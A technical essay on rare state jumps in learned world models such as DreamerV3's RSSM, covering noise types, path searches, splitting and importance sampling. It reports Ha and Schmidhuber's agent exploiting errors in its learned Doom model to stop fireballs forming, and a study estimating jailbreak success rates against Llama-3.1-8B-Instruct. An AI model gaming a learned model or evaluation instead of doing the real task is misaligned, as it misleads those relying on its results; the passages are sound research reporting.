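Noise whose spread depends on the state can cause large excursions even when every draw is Gaussian. In *Exit Time Analysis for Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations*, Rhee, Ryu and Seo (2025) studied the recursion $X_{n+1} = A_{n+1}X_n + B_{n+1}$ with random $A$ and $B$. They proved that when the recursion contracts on average, the mean time to move farther than $R$ from the origin grows as a power of $R$. This can happen even if $A$ and $B$ are Gaussian.

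A one-dimensional example shows why. Let

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + \sqrt{1 + 0.36\,x_t^2}\;\xi_t,$$

with $\xi_t$ a standard Gaussian number. The spread has a floor of 1 and grows with distance from the fixed point at 0. On average, $x^2$ increases by exactly 1 per step, because $0.64x^2 + 0.36x^2 + 1 = x^2 + 1$. Starting from 0, the mean exit time therefore equals the average value of $x^2$ on exit, which grows in proportion to $R^2$. Moving the boundary from 10 to 20 makes the wait about four times longer. With a constant spread of 1, the escape cost would rise from 18 to 72 and the wait would grow by a factor of more than $10^{23}$.

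This is consistent with Freidlin–Wentzell theory, which describes weakening noise with a fixed boundary, whereas Rhee and colleagues keep the noise fixed and move the boundary away. If a factor $\sqrt\varepsilon$ multiplies the noise in the example, the exponent of $R$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$, so the exponential dependence on $1/\varepsilon$ returns. An RSSM's recurrent state is also bounded, so $R$ can't grow without limit. The example matters for a model whose $\sigma$ increases between the attractor and the basin boundary, because an estimate based on $\sigma$ at the attractor could make jumps look far too rare.

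### Categorical latents and uniform mixing

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, which replaced the Gaussian latents with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each. The model samples one class for each variable at every step. In DreamerV3, the number of classes per variable increases with network size. The smallest model, which Hafner and colleagues used for simulated robot control, has 16 classes, the default model has 64 and the largest has 96.

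The 32-by-32 arrangement is still in use. Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo (2024), in *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, used it in an agent that learns several games in turn. The DreamerV3 model in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) has a categorical state with 1,024 entries, which is consistent with the same arrangement.

A network computes a score, or logit, $\ell_k$ for each class $k$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{\ell_k/T}$. The temperature $T$, normally 1, is a natural substitute for $\varepsilon$, because as $T$ goes to zero, the probability of a class shrinks exponentially with the gap between its logit and the highest one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* uses this gap as the barrier that a language model must overcome to leave a repetition loop. For an RSSM, the barrier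 for one step would be the sum of the gaps over all 32 latents.

DreamerV3 adds noise that this temperature does not control. With $K$ classes, the probability of class $k$ is

$$P(z = k) = 0.99\,\mathrm{softmax}(\ell)_k + \frac{0.01}{K}.$$

Each latent has a 1% chance of being sampled uniformly from all classes instead of from the network's distribution. Hafner and colleagues introduced this mixing because the training loss occasionally spiked, and they wanted to keep every distribution from becoming deterministic.

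One percent sounds negligible, but the model draws 32 latents at every step. The number that come from the uniform part follows a binomial distribution:

| Latents drawn from the uniform part in one step | Probability | Mean interval between such steps |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 27.5% | 3.6 steps |
| At least 2 | 4.1% | 25 steps |
| At least 3 | 0.40% | 250 steps |
| At least 5 | 0.0016% | 62,000 steps |

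A uniform draw can land on the network's most probable class, so slightly fewer latents change. DreamerV3 trains on batches of 16 sequences of 64 steps. If a 15-step imagined trajectory starts from every state in a batch, about one batch in four contains a step with five or more uniform draws.

When actions are discrete, the policy also draws one in a hundred from a uniform distribution, unless the engineer switches to greedy actions.

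### One large shock or many small pushes

If a jump requires $m$ particular latents to take particular classes in the same step, the uniform part of the mixture alone gives it a probability of $(0.01/32)^m$. Each replaced latent therefore adds at most $\ln 3200 \approx 8.1$ to the jump's negative log-probability, about as much as moving a Gaussian latent by four standard deviations. This bound increases with the number of latents the noise replaces, but not with how far the replacement moves the recurrent state.

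We can replace the Gaussian noise in the toy model with a rare shock that moves the state by −1.5 and has a probability of 1 in 3,200 per step. A single shock carries the state from 1 across the boundary at 0, so the mean wait is 3,200 steps, compared with about a million for Gaussian noise at $\varepsilon = 0.025$.

If the shock is reduced to −0.6, one shock moves the state only to 0.4, and the dynamics then pull it back towards 1. A second shock must arrive within five steps to push the state over the boundary, so the mean wait rises to about two million steps. Splitting one push into two lowered the action from 2.5 to 1.34 under Gaussian noise, but here it doubles the action.

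A Gaussian jump needs no unusual draw, but a jump caused by mixing can start with several improbable classes in one step. A monitor could detect such a jump by counting the latents whose sampled class had a probability below 0.1%. This requires the sampled classes. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* analyzes the softmax probabilities instead, which would not reveal an improbable draw until it had changed the recurrent state.

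Nobody seems to have measured how many latents must be replaced to push a trained DreamerV3 model out of a metastable region. Common shocks may do little harm, because the posterior has the same 1% mixing and so the model trains with them. During training, however, the next image can correct the damage, while a prior rollout has no images to correct it.

The study by Berger and colleagues does not settle the matter either, because their categorical RSSM left out the other changes made in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, presumably including the mixing.

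A simple experiment could estimate how often single-step shocks cause jumps. It would take settled latent states, replace $m$ randomly chosen latents with uniform draws in a single step, and record the fraction $f_m$ of rollouts that end in another region. The estimate is the sum of $P(m)\,f_m$ over $m$, where $P(m)$ is the binomial probability of $m$ replacements. If three replacements caused a jump 1% of the time, they alone would cause about one jump every 27,000 steps. The experiment would miss jumps that need several shocks in quick succession, or a shock combined with ordinary noise.

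### Gaussian, heavy-tailed and bounded noise

Weak non-Gaussian noise need not lead to exponentially long waits between transitions. In heavy-tailed noise, such as Lévy noise, the probability of a draw larger than $x$ falls only as $x^{-\alpha}$. If the noise has scale $s$ and the boundary is a distance $d$ away, one draw crosses it with a probability of roughly $(s/d)^\alpha$, so the mean wait is about $(d/s)^\alpha$ steps. The wait depends on the width of the basin and hardly at all on the height of the barrier, because a single large draw can move the state across the boundary without passing through the points in between.

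Bounded noise may never cause a transition, because even its largest draws may be too small to overcome the pull towards an attractor. In the toy model, the pull towards 1 is at most 0.0385 per step. If no draw exceeds 0.025, the state can never get past the point where the pull is strongest, however long the rollout. Rhee and colleagues similarly have to assume that their process can reach arbitrarily distant states, since otherwise the mean exit time from a large enough region would be infinite.

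The following comparison uses the toy model for the first three rows and a categorical RSSM for the last:

| Noise | Change | Effect on the mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Halve the amplitude ($\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.025) | About 1,500 times longer |
| Heavy-tailed, $\alpha = 1.5$ | Halve the amplitude | About 2.8 times longer |
| Bounded | Halve the largest draw, from 0.05 to 0.025 | Jump becomes impossible |
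| Uniform mixing, any five latents needed | Halve the mixing from 1% to 0.5% | About 29 times longer |

Uniform mixing combines features of bounded and heavy-tailed noise. Its shocks are bounded because each latent has a fixed set of classes. But every combination of classes has a positive probability at every step, at least $10^{-112}$ for 32 latents of 32 classes. A jump is therefore impossible only if no sequence of latents leads to the other region. As with heavy tails, the wait follows a power law, here in the mixing probability. When that probability is small, the exponent is the number of replacements the jump requires.

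Writing the mixing probability as $e^{-1/\varepsilon}$ and letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero recovers the exponential theory, with the number of replaced latents as the action. DreamerV3's mixing probability of 1% corresponds to $\varepsilon \approx 0.22$. Lowering only the softmax temperature does not recover the theory, because the uniform part of the mixture remains and the mean waiting time levels off at a finite value.

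Categorical latents also rule out the smooth density that Berglund's reduction to a finite Markov chain requires. With a greedy policy, only finitely many states are reachable from a given start in any fixed number of steps, so treating several steps as one does not produce a density either. Sampling continuous actions might restore one.

### The dreamed shooting game

The best-known experiment on changing a world model's noise predates the RSSM. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained agents entirely inside a learned version of a scene from the shooting game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. An agent solves the task if it averages above 750 over 100 runs.

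They first recorded 10,000 runs of an agent acting at random and trained a network to compress each image into 64 numbers. A recurrent network then learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. It predicts a mixture of Gaussians, which is sampled by picking one of the Gaussians at random and then drawing from it. This lets the model represent distinct outcomes, such as a monster shooting or staying put. An evolutionary algorithm trained the controller, which has only 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible in the game simulated by the recurrent network.

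A temperature $\tau$ controlled the randomness. The usual rule for such mixtures raises each weight to the power $1/\tau$, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and narrows each Gaussian as the temperature falls. In an invented example, shooting has a weight of 5% and staying put has 95%. At $\tau = 0.5$, the chance of shooting falls to 0.3%, and at $\tau = 0.1$ to less than one in a trillion. At $\tau = 1.15$, it rises to about 7%.

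Ha and Schmidhuber found that at $\tau = 0.1$ the monsters never shot, whatever the agent did, because the model could no longer switch to the outcome in which a fireball forms. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
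| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. They got near-perfect scores in the imagined game because it had hardly any danger. Turning down the noise to prevent false jumps can therefore also remove real hazards from the predictions.

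The best score in the real game came from a temperature slightly above the one the model had learned. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to the agent's tendency to exploit errors in the model. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that stopped fireballs from forming or made them vanish, and more noise made such tricks less reliable. Too much noise made the imagined game too hard to learn from. The ± figures describe variation between runs of the game, so they don't show how much the best temperature would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

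The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports the same best score of 1092 and again recommends a higher temperature to discourage the agent from exploiting the model. The code described in *world models experiments* (2018) sets the temperature for the imagined Doom game to 1.25. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the experiment as a case of an agent playing the model instead of the game.

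Later RSSMs kept the randomness but dropped the adjustable temperature. The PlaNet paper also argues that a planner can easily exploit a deterministic model, but PlaNet's planner samples from the learned distribution unchanged. The published settings of DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 include no sampling temperature. DreamerV3's uniform mixing adds randomness, but its purpose is to stabilize training.

Temperature is still a standard setting in language models and involves a similar trade-off there. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reports that GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models, produce coherent text only in a narrow range of temperatures, between repetition and incoherence. For some prompts, no temperature works. The paper also reports tests of three methods that adjust the temperature or roll back the text when a loop begins. All three removed exact loops,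 but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

Adding a temperature to DreamerV3 would have a limited effect unless the engineer also reduced the mixing. Suppose a jump needs one latent to take a class whose logit is 8 below the highest. Without mixing, the chance of a jump over a 15-step rollout is about 0.5% at $T = 1$, and halving the temperature makes it about 3,000 times smaller. With 1% mixing over 32 classes, halving the temperature reduces the chance only from about 1% to 0.5%.

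## Computing jump probabilities for a trained model

An RSSM is a differentiable program, so an engineer can search for its lowest-action jump with the same gradient methods that trained it. This search gives the jump's route and its action. Estimating the probability of a jump also requires simulation, and when jumps are rare, the simulation has to concentrate on the rollouts most likely to produce one.

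### Searching for the cheapest path

The search resembles planning. A planner adjusts the actions to reach a goal. A path search keeps the policy fixed and adjusts the latent draws, looking for the least unusual draws that lead to an unsafe state. *Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory* (2018) describes the same link to optimal control in continuous time. For an RSSM with Gaussian latents and a greedy policy, the procedure is:

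1. Locate the attractors with the noise off, and start from one of them. For a gait, try several phases of the cycle.
2. Choose a function $g(h)$ that is negative outside the target region, zero on its edge and positive inside. For a fall, it could be a threshold height minus the decoded height of the robot's body.
3. Pick a number of steps $T$ and small random displacements $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$, in units of the latents' own standard deviations. Unroll $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, u_t)$.
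4. Use gradient descent to minimise $\tfrac12\sum_t |u_t|^2$ while requiring $g(h_T) = 0$.
5. Repeat with many random starts and several values of $T$, and keep the cheapest path.

Pan and Schorlepp (2026), in *Computing rare events in Lévy-driven systems via optimal control*, enforce the constraint in step 4 with an augmented Lagrangian. For an RSSM, this means minimising

$$\tfrac12\sum_t |u_t|^2 - \lambda\, g(h_T) + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\, g(h_T)^2$$

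and then replacing $\lambda$ with $\lambda - \mu\, g(h_T)$, over and over. As long as the path falls short of the target, $\lambda$ rises and makes falling short more expensive. Pan and Schorlepp get the gradients by automatic differentiation and check that independent starts lead to the same path. *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2023) uses the same approach for Gaussian noise in systems with very many dimensions.

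Searching over draws suits an RSSM because its noise acts in only some directions. Any list of displacements produces a path the model could take, whereas a search over latent states would keep producing steps the noise cannot make. The method also extends beyond Gaussian noise. Pan and Schorlepp replace the quadratic penalty with one that grows more slowly for large displacements, which describes noise made up of many small random kicks. Categorical latents are harder because gradient descent can't move gradually from one class to another. One could instead search over combinations of classes and penalize each class by its negative log-probability.

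Backpropagating through many steps predicted by a learned model can make updates unstable and trap the optimiser in local minima, according to *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for world-model research. Its gradient planner offers gradient clipping and several random starts as safeguards.

A search can converge cleanly to the wrong path, as can happen in the Maier–Stein model when the search starts on the axis. Because a path with lower action may always remain undiscovered, the result doesn't give an upper bound on the jump probability. Each ordered pair of attractors also needs its own search, so three attractors require six searches.

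Sometimes an engineer has recorded trajectories but not the model that produced them. For this case, Liaw, Du and Du (2026), in *Action Learning for Scientific Simulations*, learned the action by training a network to distinguish real trajectories from those of a simple reference process. They tested the method on a system with two wells by computing paths with the learned action and evaluating the true action of each path. The values were 0.253 for a duration of 4 and 0.251 for a duration of 16, compared with 0.253 and 0.250 for paths computed from the exact equations. Fitting a cubic curve to the observed velocities gave much worse paths, with values of 0.319 and 0.613.

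### Why the cheapest path takes so long

The least-action path leaves an attractor about as slowly as the noise-free dynamics would return to it. In the toy model, the path takes about ten steps to move from a distance of 0.001 to 0.01, and about ten more to reach 0.1. A path that starts exactly at the attractor can always reduce its action slightly by starting more slowly.

In practice, the cost soon barely falls as the path gets longer. In the toy model, 50 steps bring the cost of reaching the boundary within about 0.001 of its minimum. One can therefore lengthen the path until the cost stops falling, but *Potential landscape of high dimensional nonlinear stochastic dynamics with large noise* (2016) reports that the computed path may pass through an extra saddle if it is too long.

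For an RSSM, the search can also skip the slow start. Near a stable fixed point $h^*$, the matrix $C$ from the linear approximation gives the penalty for every small deviation. The search can begin at $h_0 = h^* + C^{1/2}v$, add a penalty of $\tfrac12|v|^2$ for reaching that point, and optimise $v$ together with the displacements. In the toy model, this formula gives a penalty of 0.0090 for reaching 0.9, compared with the true value of 0.0083.

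Geometric minimum action methods remove time altogether. On the cheapest path with unlimited time, the speed at every point is already known, because it equals the size of the drift, measured relative to the noise. The cost then depends only on the shape of the curve. For a curve $\varphi(s)$ with $s$ running from 0 to 1, Yan gives it as

$$\hat S = \int_0^1 \Big( |\varphi'|_D\,|b(\varphi)|_D - \langle \varphi',\, D^{-1} b(\varphi)\rangle \Big)\,ds, \qquad |v|_D = \sqrt{\langle v, D^{-1}v\rangle}.$$

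The integrand is zero where the curve follows the drift $b$ and largest where it runs directly against it. In the toy model, the integral from 1 to 0 reduces to the integral of $x - x^3$, which gives 1/4. The algorithm spaces its points evenly along the curve, so it doesn't waste most of them near the attractor.

This formula requires an invertible noise matrix $D$, which an RSSM lacks. Yan also describes a more general version that avoids the inverse, and provides a Python package in which the user writes one function and automatic differentiation supplies the rest. However, that treatment covers only continuous time, and an RSSM may take large steps, so unrolling the model itself is safer.

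Neither kind of search guarantees finding the path with the least action overall, but a grid method can, up to the resolution of its grid. The ordered upwind method starts at the attractor and works outwards, at each step fixing the quasi-potential at the remaining grid point where it is lowest. With 100 points per axis, it needs 10,000 points in two dimensions and a million in three, but $10^{400}$ if $h$ has 200 dimensions. Yan considers it practical only in two or three dimensions.

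### The cost of direct simulation

The simplest way to estimate a jump probability $p$ is to run $N$ rollouts and count the jumps. The count averages $Np$ and varies by about $\sqrt{Np}$, so the relative error is $1/\sqrt{Np}$. To get a relative error of $\delta$, one needs

$$N \approx \frac{1}{p\,\delta^2}$$

rollouts. For $p = 10^{-7}$ and an error of 10%, that is a billion.

Direct simulation of an RSSM does not require decoding images, so each step takes little computation. Suppose a graphics processor simulates a million latent steps per second and each rollout has 50 steps. Measuring a probability of $10^{-5}$ to within 10% takes about eight minutes, $10^{-7}$ takes 14 hours and $10^{-9}$ takes 58 days. Direct simulation is therefore worth trying first, and it can be used to check the other methods on less rare events.

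### Splitting a rare jump into common steps

Splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones. It requires a progress measure, which is a number that rises as a rollout gets closer to the unsafe set, and a series of levels, the last of which marks the unsafe set itself. The probability of reaching the last level is then a product:

$$p = P(\text{level } 1)\; P(\text{level } 2 \mid \text{level } 1)\cdots P(\text{level } m \mid \text{level } m-1).$$

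Suppose 200 of 1,000 rollouts reach level 1. The algorithm saves the latent state at which each of the 200 first reached it and discards the other 800. It then starts 1,000 new rollouts from copies of the saved states, with fresh random draws, and counts how many reach level 2. If the probability is for a fixed horizon, each new rollout runs only for the steps its parent had left.

If a jump requires crossing ten levels, each with a probability of 0.2, its probability is $0.2^{10} \approx 10^{-7}$. With 1,000 rollouts per level, the estimate at each level has a relative variance of $0.8/(0.2 \times 1000) = 0.004$. The ten variances add up to 0.04, which gives a relative error of 20%. This takes 10,000 rollouts, while direct simulation would need 250 million for the same error. The real error is larger because many copies share the same ancestors, and repeating the whole calculation several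 times gives an estimate of it.

Short rollouts leave little time for copies to become different from each other. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle for brief weather events such as a day of heavy rain, and a 16-step imagined trajectory could have the same problem. Subset simulation, a closely related method, avoids restarting halfway by treating all of a rollout's random numbers as one input. For 16 steps with 30 latents, that is a list $\xi$ of 480 numbers. To create a new rollout from one that has reached the current level, one can propose

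$$\xi' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\;\xi + \beta\,\zeta,$$

with $\zeta$ a list of fresh Gaussian numbers and $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and keep it if the new rollout also reaches the level. Otherwise, the old one stays. This rule preserves the Gaussian distribution of the draws, apart from the requirement to reach the level.

### How a poor progress measure ruins the estimate

Suppose the progress measure is how low the robot's body has sunk, but most falls begin with a foot slipping while the body is still at normal height. Splitting then keeps copying rollouts in which the robot crouches and gets up again. If one rollout in 10,000 contains a slip, a first batch of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one, and the algorithm will probably discard that rollout because the robot isn't crouching. Most runs will miss these falls and report a probability that is far too low.

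The best measure is the committor, the probability that a rollout from the current state will reach the target before it returns to the attractor. For a fixed horizon, the equivalent is the probability of reaching the target within the remaining steps. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) quotes a proof that, with very many rollouts, even the worst measure gives a variance at most about twice that of direct simulation. This bound is of little use at $p = 10^{-7}$, because direct simulation with 1,000 rollouts returns zero 99.99% of the time.

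*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) used splitting with 400 parallel simulations to estimate how often a climate model produces extreme heat waves. When the progress measure was the current temperature, the results levelled off beyond heat waves that occur once in about 100 years, as if hotter ones were impossible. Ranking the simulations by forecasts from a fast neural network instead gave accurate frequencies for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, checked against 50,000 direct simulations. For a 10,000-year event, this method was usually over 100 times as efficient as direct simulation, although for France the gain in precision was only about tenfold.

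An engineer could do the same with an RSSM by running a small batch of rollouts from each candidate state, or by training a network to predict which states lead to a fall. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) describes how to estimate the committor with a Markov chain built from data and use it as the progress measure. For language models, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal representations to decide which partial texts to sample more, without extra training.

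### SCARCE and learned measures of progress

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also builds the progress measure from learned representations, but uses it for subset simulation. An encoder turns each input into a vector, and a "ruler" scores how close that vector is to those of known failures, for example by its distance from their centre. At each level, SCARCE sets the threshold so that about 10% of the samples pass.

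The researchers first tested SCARCE on a classifier of handwritten digits, estimating how often a random disturbance changes the answer. A million direct samples for each of 100 images gave reference probabilities averaging 0.403%. The five best rulers gave averages between 0.402% and 0.403%, while conventional subset simulation gave 0.96%. SCARCE's mean absolute error was about 400 to 500 times smaller than that of subset simulation. The test is better evidence that SCARCE is accurate than that it needs fewer samples, because the event is not very rare and direct simulation could measure its probability to within 10% using about 25,000 samples.

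In the other test, one language model tried to get Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to break its safety rules, and a third model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the answers. The ruler's score was the position of the judge's hidden states along the direction in which they vary most. SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The best type of ruler depended on the task. One of the top five from the digit test was off by 57% here. With attack texts of a different style, the error was about 42%, and recalibrating the method on the new data reduced it to 2.9%.

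These jailbreaks were rare only because the researchers assumed that as few as one in 1,000 users are attackers. The attacks themselves succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. The test therefore provides little evidence about events that need a long series of unlucky draws, such as a jump.

SCARCE also comes with a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the result is at most 20 times the true probability, provided the estimates at each level are not biased upwards. The result could still be far too low, which is the more dangerous error when assessing the risk of a fall.

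Nobody seems to have applied SCARCE to a world model. The model would already provide the encoder, since $h$ is a learned representation, and recorded falls could supply the known failures. But a state can be close to the failures in latent space and still be unlikely to lead to one, so a measure based on predicted outcomes would probably work better.

*Data-Driven Transport Geometry for Rare Events in Metastable Systems* (Kawasaki-Borruat and Vandergheynst, ICML workshop, 2026) presents a way to learn the shape of the route between two basins from trajectories that have already crossed. The method connects neighbouring points into a graph and uses a random walk on it to build a new random process, without knowing the original forces. In a landscape with two basins joined by a curved tube, 11% of the new process's trajectories crossed within 5 time units, whereas 8.7% of the original system's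 crossed within 50. The new process crosses more often because its training data consisted of crossings. The researchers say it approximates the rough geometry of transitions, not their exact rates. It could suggest starting points for a path search or a progress measure for splitting, but it can't supply the jump probability.

### Steering the noise

Importance sampling makes jumps common by changing the distribution of the random draws, and then corrects for the change. A path search provides an obvious choice. At $\varepsilon = 1$, one adds the displacement $u_t^*$ of the minimum action path to each draw, so that $\xi_t = u_t^* + \xi_t'$ with $\xi_t'$ an ordinary Gaussian draw. Each rollout that jumps then counts not as 1 but as its weight

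$$w = \exp\Big(-\sum_t u_t^*\cdot \xi_t + \tfrac12\sum_t |u_t^*|^2\Big),$$

which is the probability density of its draws under the original noise divided by their density under the steered noise. The average over all rollouts, with zeros for those that don't jump, estimates the jump probability.

When importance sampling works, it needs far fewer samples than direct simulation. Suppose the robot falls to the left if a single Gaussian draw exceeds 5.2, which has a probability of $10^{-7}$. If the mean of the draw is moved to 5.2, the robot falls in half of all samples, and about 600 samples are enough to estimate the original probability with a relative error of 10%.

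Now suppose the robot also falls to the right if the draw is below −5.2. This doubles the true probability of a fall, but the steered samples lie more than ten standard deviations away from the second route. Only about one in $10^{25}$ would take it, and that sample would have a weight of more than $10^{17}$. The engineer would get an answer of $10^{-7}$ with a reported error of 10% and no sign that half of the falls are missing. Steering half of the samples towards each side fixes this, and 600 samples are again enough, but only if the path search has found both routes.

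A defensive mixture leaves a fraction $\alpha$ of the rollouts unsteered, which caps every importance weight at $1/\alpha$. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this bound to certify failure probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a rollout that takes a newly discovered route can have a weight of at most 10. However, the unsteered rollouts find such routes no faster than direct simulation would. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, therefore search for the failure regions first and then fit the sampling distribution. They caution that even a finite variance does not ensure stable results with a limited number of samples.

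Importance sampling can also become inaccurate over long rollouts. Noise can carry a steered trajectory back to the attractor, where the steering starts pushing again, and a few such trajectories get very large weights and dominate the average (Spiliopoulos, 2017, *Importance sampling for metastable and multiscale dynamical systems*). This happens even if the steering responds to the current state instead of following a fixed sequence of pushes. In one dimension, Spiliopoulos compared steering along the most likely path with steering that hardly pushes near the attractor until little time is left. Both worked well over short horizons, but the first became much less accurate over long ones. The second kept a relative error of about 1 per sample, or 10% with 100 samples, even for a probability of $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$.

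Building such a scheme for a 200-dimensional recurrent state would be difficult. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty with simulated robots. They use a learned risk score to choose difficult terrain and external forces, and mix in uniform choices so that every option stays possible. They note that multiplying the corrections over many steps can still produce large weights.

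Splitting is therefore the better default for an RSSM. It needs no such weights or path search, and it works equally well with categorical latents. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) similarly notes that a bad progress measure can make splitting worse than direct simulation, but that importance sampling may have infinite variance.

### Checking the path against simulated jumps

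To check the path search and the simulations against each other, one can plot the logarithm of the simulated mean escape time against $1/\varepsilon$. The slope at weak noise should be close to the escape cost computed by the path search. *A primer on noise-induced transitions in applied dynamical systems* (2017) simulated 10,000 particles at each of several noise levels in a one-dimensional well and found excellent agreement with the escape-time formula.

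If jumps are too rare at $\varepsilon = 1$, one can measure them at stronger noise and extrapolate. With an escape cost of 16 and a prefactor of 10 steps, the mean escape time is about 30,000 steps at $\varepsilon = 2$, 430,000 at 1.5 and 89 million at 1. The first two are easy to measure, and a straight line through their logarithms, plotted against $1/\varepsilon$, predicts the third. The prediction is unreliable if the true relationship bends, so a few more noise scales should be measured to check.

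A slope well below the computed action suggests that the search missed a path with lower action. A slope above it can mean that most escapes take a wider route with a higher action, or that the noise is too strong for the formula, as in the toy model when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.1.

The other check compares the computed path with the routes of jumps saved from direct simulation or splitting. Aligning the jumps at the moment they cross the basin boundary shows whether they cluster around the path. If a separate cluster appears elsewhere, a new path search can start from it.

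Disagreement between the simulated and computed paths is less worrying near the boundary. In *Saddle avoidance of noise-induced transitions in multiscale systems* (2023), simulated transitions followed the computed path through the saddle at some relative speeds of the system's variables. At others, they left the path near the boundary and crossed before reaching the saddle. *Minimum Action Path theory reveals the details of stochastic biochemical transitions* (2017) also found the computed path least accurate near the exit. Where the quasi-potential is almost flat along the boundary, crossing a little early requires very little extra action, so the computed escape action can be right even if the last part of the path is wrong.

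The fluid simulations in which transitions to turbulence missed the minimum action path may be a case of this. *Does rare, noise-induced, bypass transition in plane Couette flow bypass instantons?* (2024) considers whether the splitting algorithm had sampled the wrong paths, but finds the results consistent with a very flat saddle that trajectories bypass at finite noise. An engineer with a similar mismatch in an RSSM can test this explanation by lowering $\varepsilon$ and checking whether the crossings move towards the saddle.

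## Whether a learned model jumps as often as the real system

Path searches and splitting give the model's jump rate. The real robot may fall more or less often than that, even if the model's ordinary predictions are good.

### Three reasons for a predicted fall

Suppose an RSSM predicts that a walking robot will fall about once in 100,000 steps. The prediction may reflect real random events, such as gusts of wind or loose stones that sometimes topple the robot, and a good model should reproduce these falls at the right frequency. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric. It also covers fixed facts hidden from the camera, such as ice under snow, because they appear random given the model's inputs.

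The training data may instead contain too few examples of the state. The resulting uncertainty is epistemic, and more data reduces it. A standard RSSM has a single set of weights, so it can represent this uncertainty only by widening the distribution of $z$. A stance that is rare in the training data and a slippery one can then have equally wide distributions, and the noise can cause a jump from either.

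Finally, the training procedure may add jumps that neither the world nor a lack of data explains.

Retraining helps tell these cases apart. If the jump rate varies widely between models trained with different random seeds, the model probably needs more data. If the rate hardly varies between seeds, does not change as data are added and still exceeds the real frequency, the training procedure is the more likely cause. Confirming that a jump represents a real random event requires comparing the model with the real system.

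The benchmarks researchers usually use for RSSMs contain almost no real random events. Becker and Neumann (2022) point out in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the standard tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots, have deterministic simulation and rendering. The same starting state and actions always lead to the same outcome. A jump in a model of such a task must therefore come from a lack of data, a fault in training, or something the images didn't show.

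### How small errors change the rate

The jump rate is roughly proportional to $e^{-\bar V/\varepsilon}$, so an error in the noise variance changes the exponent. If the model overstates the variance by a fraction $\delta$, the rate grows by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{\bar V}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\right).$$

An error of 20% in the variance, which is only about 10% in the standard deviation, has the following effects:

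| Escape cost over noise, $\bar V/\varepsilon$ | Variance 20% too high | Variance 20% too low |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 times as many jumps | 1.9 times fewer |
| 5 | 2.3 times as many | 3.5 times fewer |
| 10 | 5.3 times as many | 12 times fewer |
| 20 | 28 times as many | 150 times fewer |

The rarer the jump, the more accurate the model has to be. Data are plentiful near an attractor, so random error is small there. With 10,000 independent steps, an estimate of the variance has a standard error of 1.4%, and an error of that size changes the rate by about 15% when $\bar V/\varepsilon$ is 10. A 20% error in the variance is more likely to come from a bias in training, which more data would not remove.

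The escape barrier $\bar V$ also depends on the dynamics near the saddle, where data are scarcest. In the toy model at $\varepsilon = 0.025$, where $\bar V/\varepsilon$ is 10, the half of the escape route from 0.5 to the saddle at 0 accounts for 44% of the barrier. The state spends less than 0.1% of its time there, about nine steps on average in a recording of 10,000. The pull towards the attractor there averages about 0.02 per step, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.07, so nine steps are too few to tell whether there is any pull. A model that missed the pull there would have a barrier of 0.14 instead of 0.25 and, judging by the exponent, would jump about 80 times too often.

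A neural network extends the pattern it found near the attractor to other regions instead of estimating each region separately, so the accuracy of its jump rate depends on how well that pattern holds at the saddle. A model may also predict too few falls if it pulls its predictions back towards familiar states, as Berger and colleagues observed in RSSMs.

### Overstated noise in RSSMs

Becker and Neumann found a bias of this kind in RSSM training. The model infers each latent from the previous latent, the previous action and the current image. It does no smoothing, meaning that it never uses later images to correct earlier latents.

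They illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. Someone holding a box tells you it contains a hamster, and you believe them. Then a cat jumps out of the box. The sensible conclusion is that the person lied, but the RSSM's assumptions don't let you revise your earlier belief, so you have to conclude that hamsters can turn into cats. If one person in 100 lies about the box, a model that always infers a hamster from what it is told learns that a hamster becomes a cat about 1% of the time.

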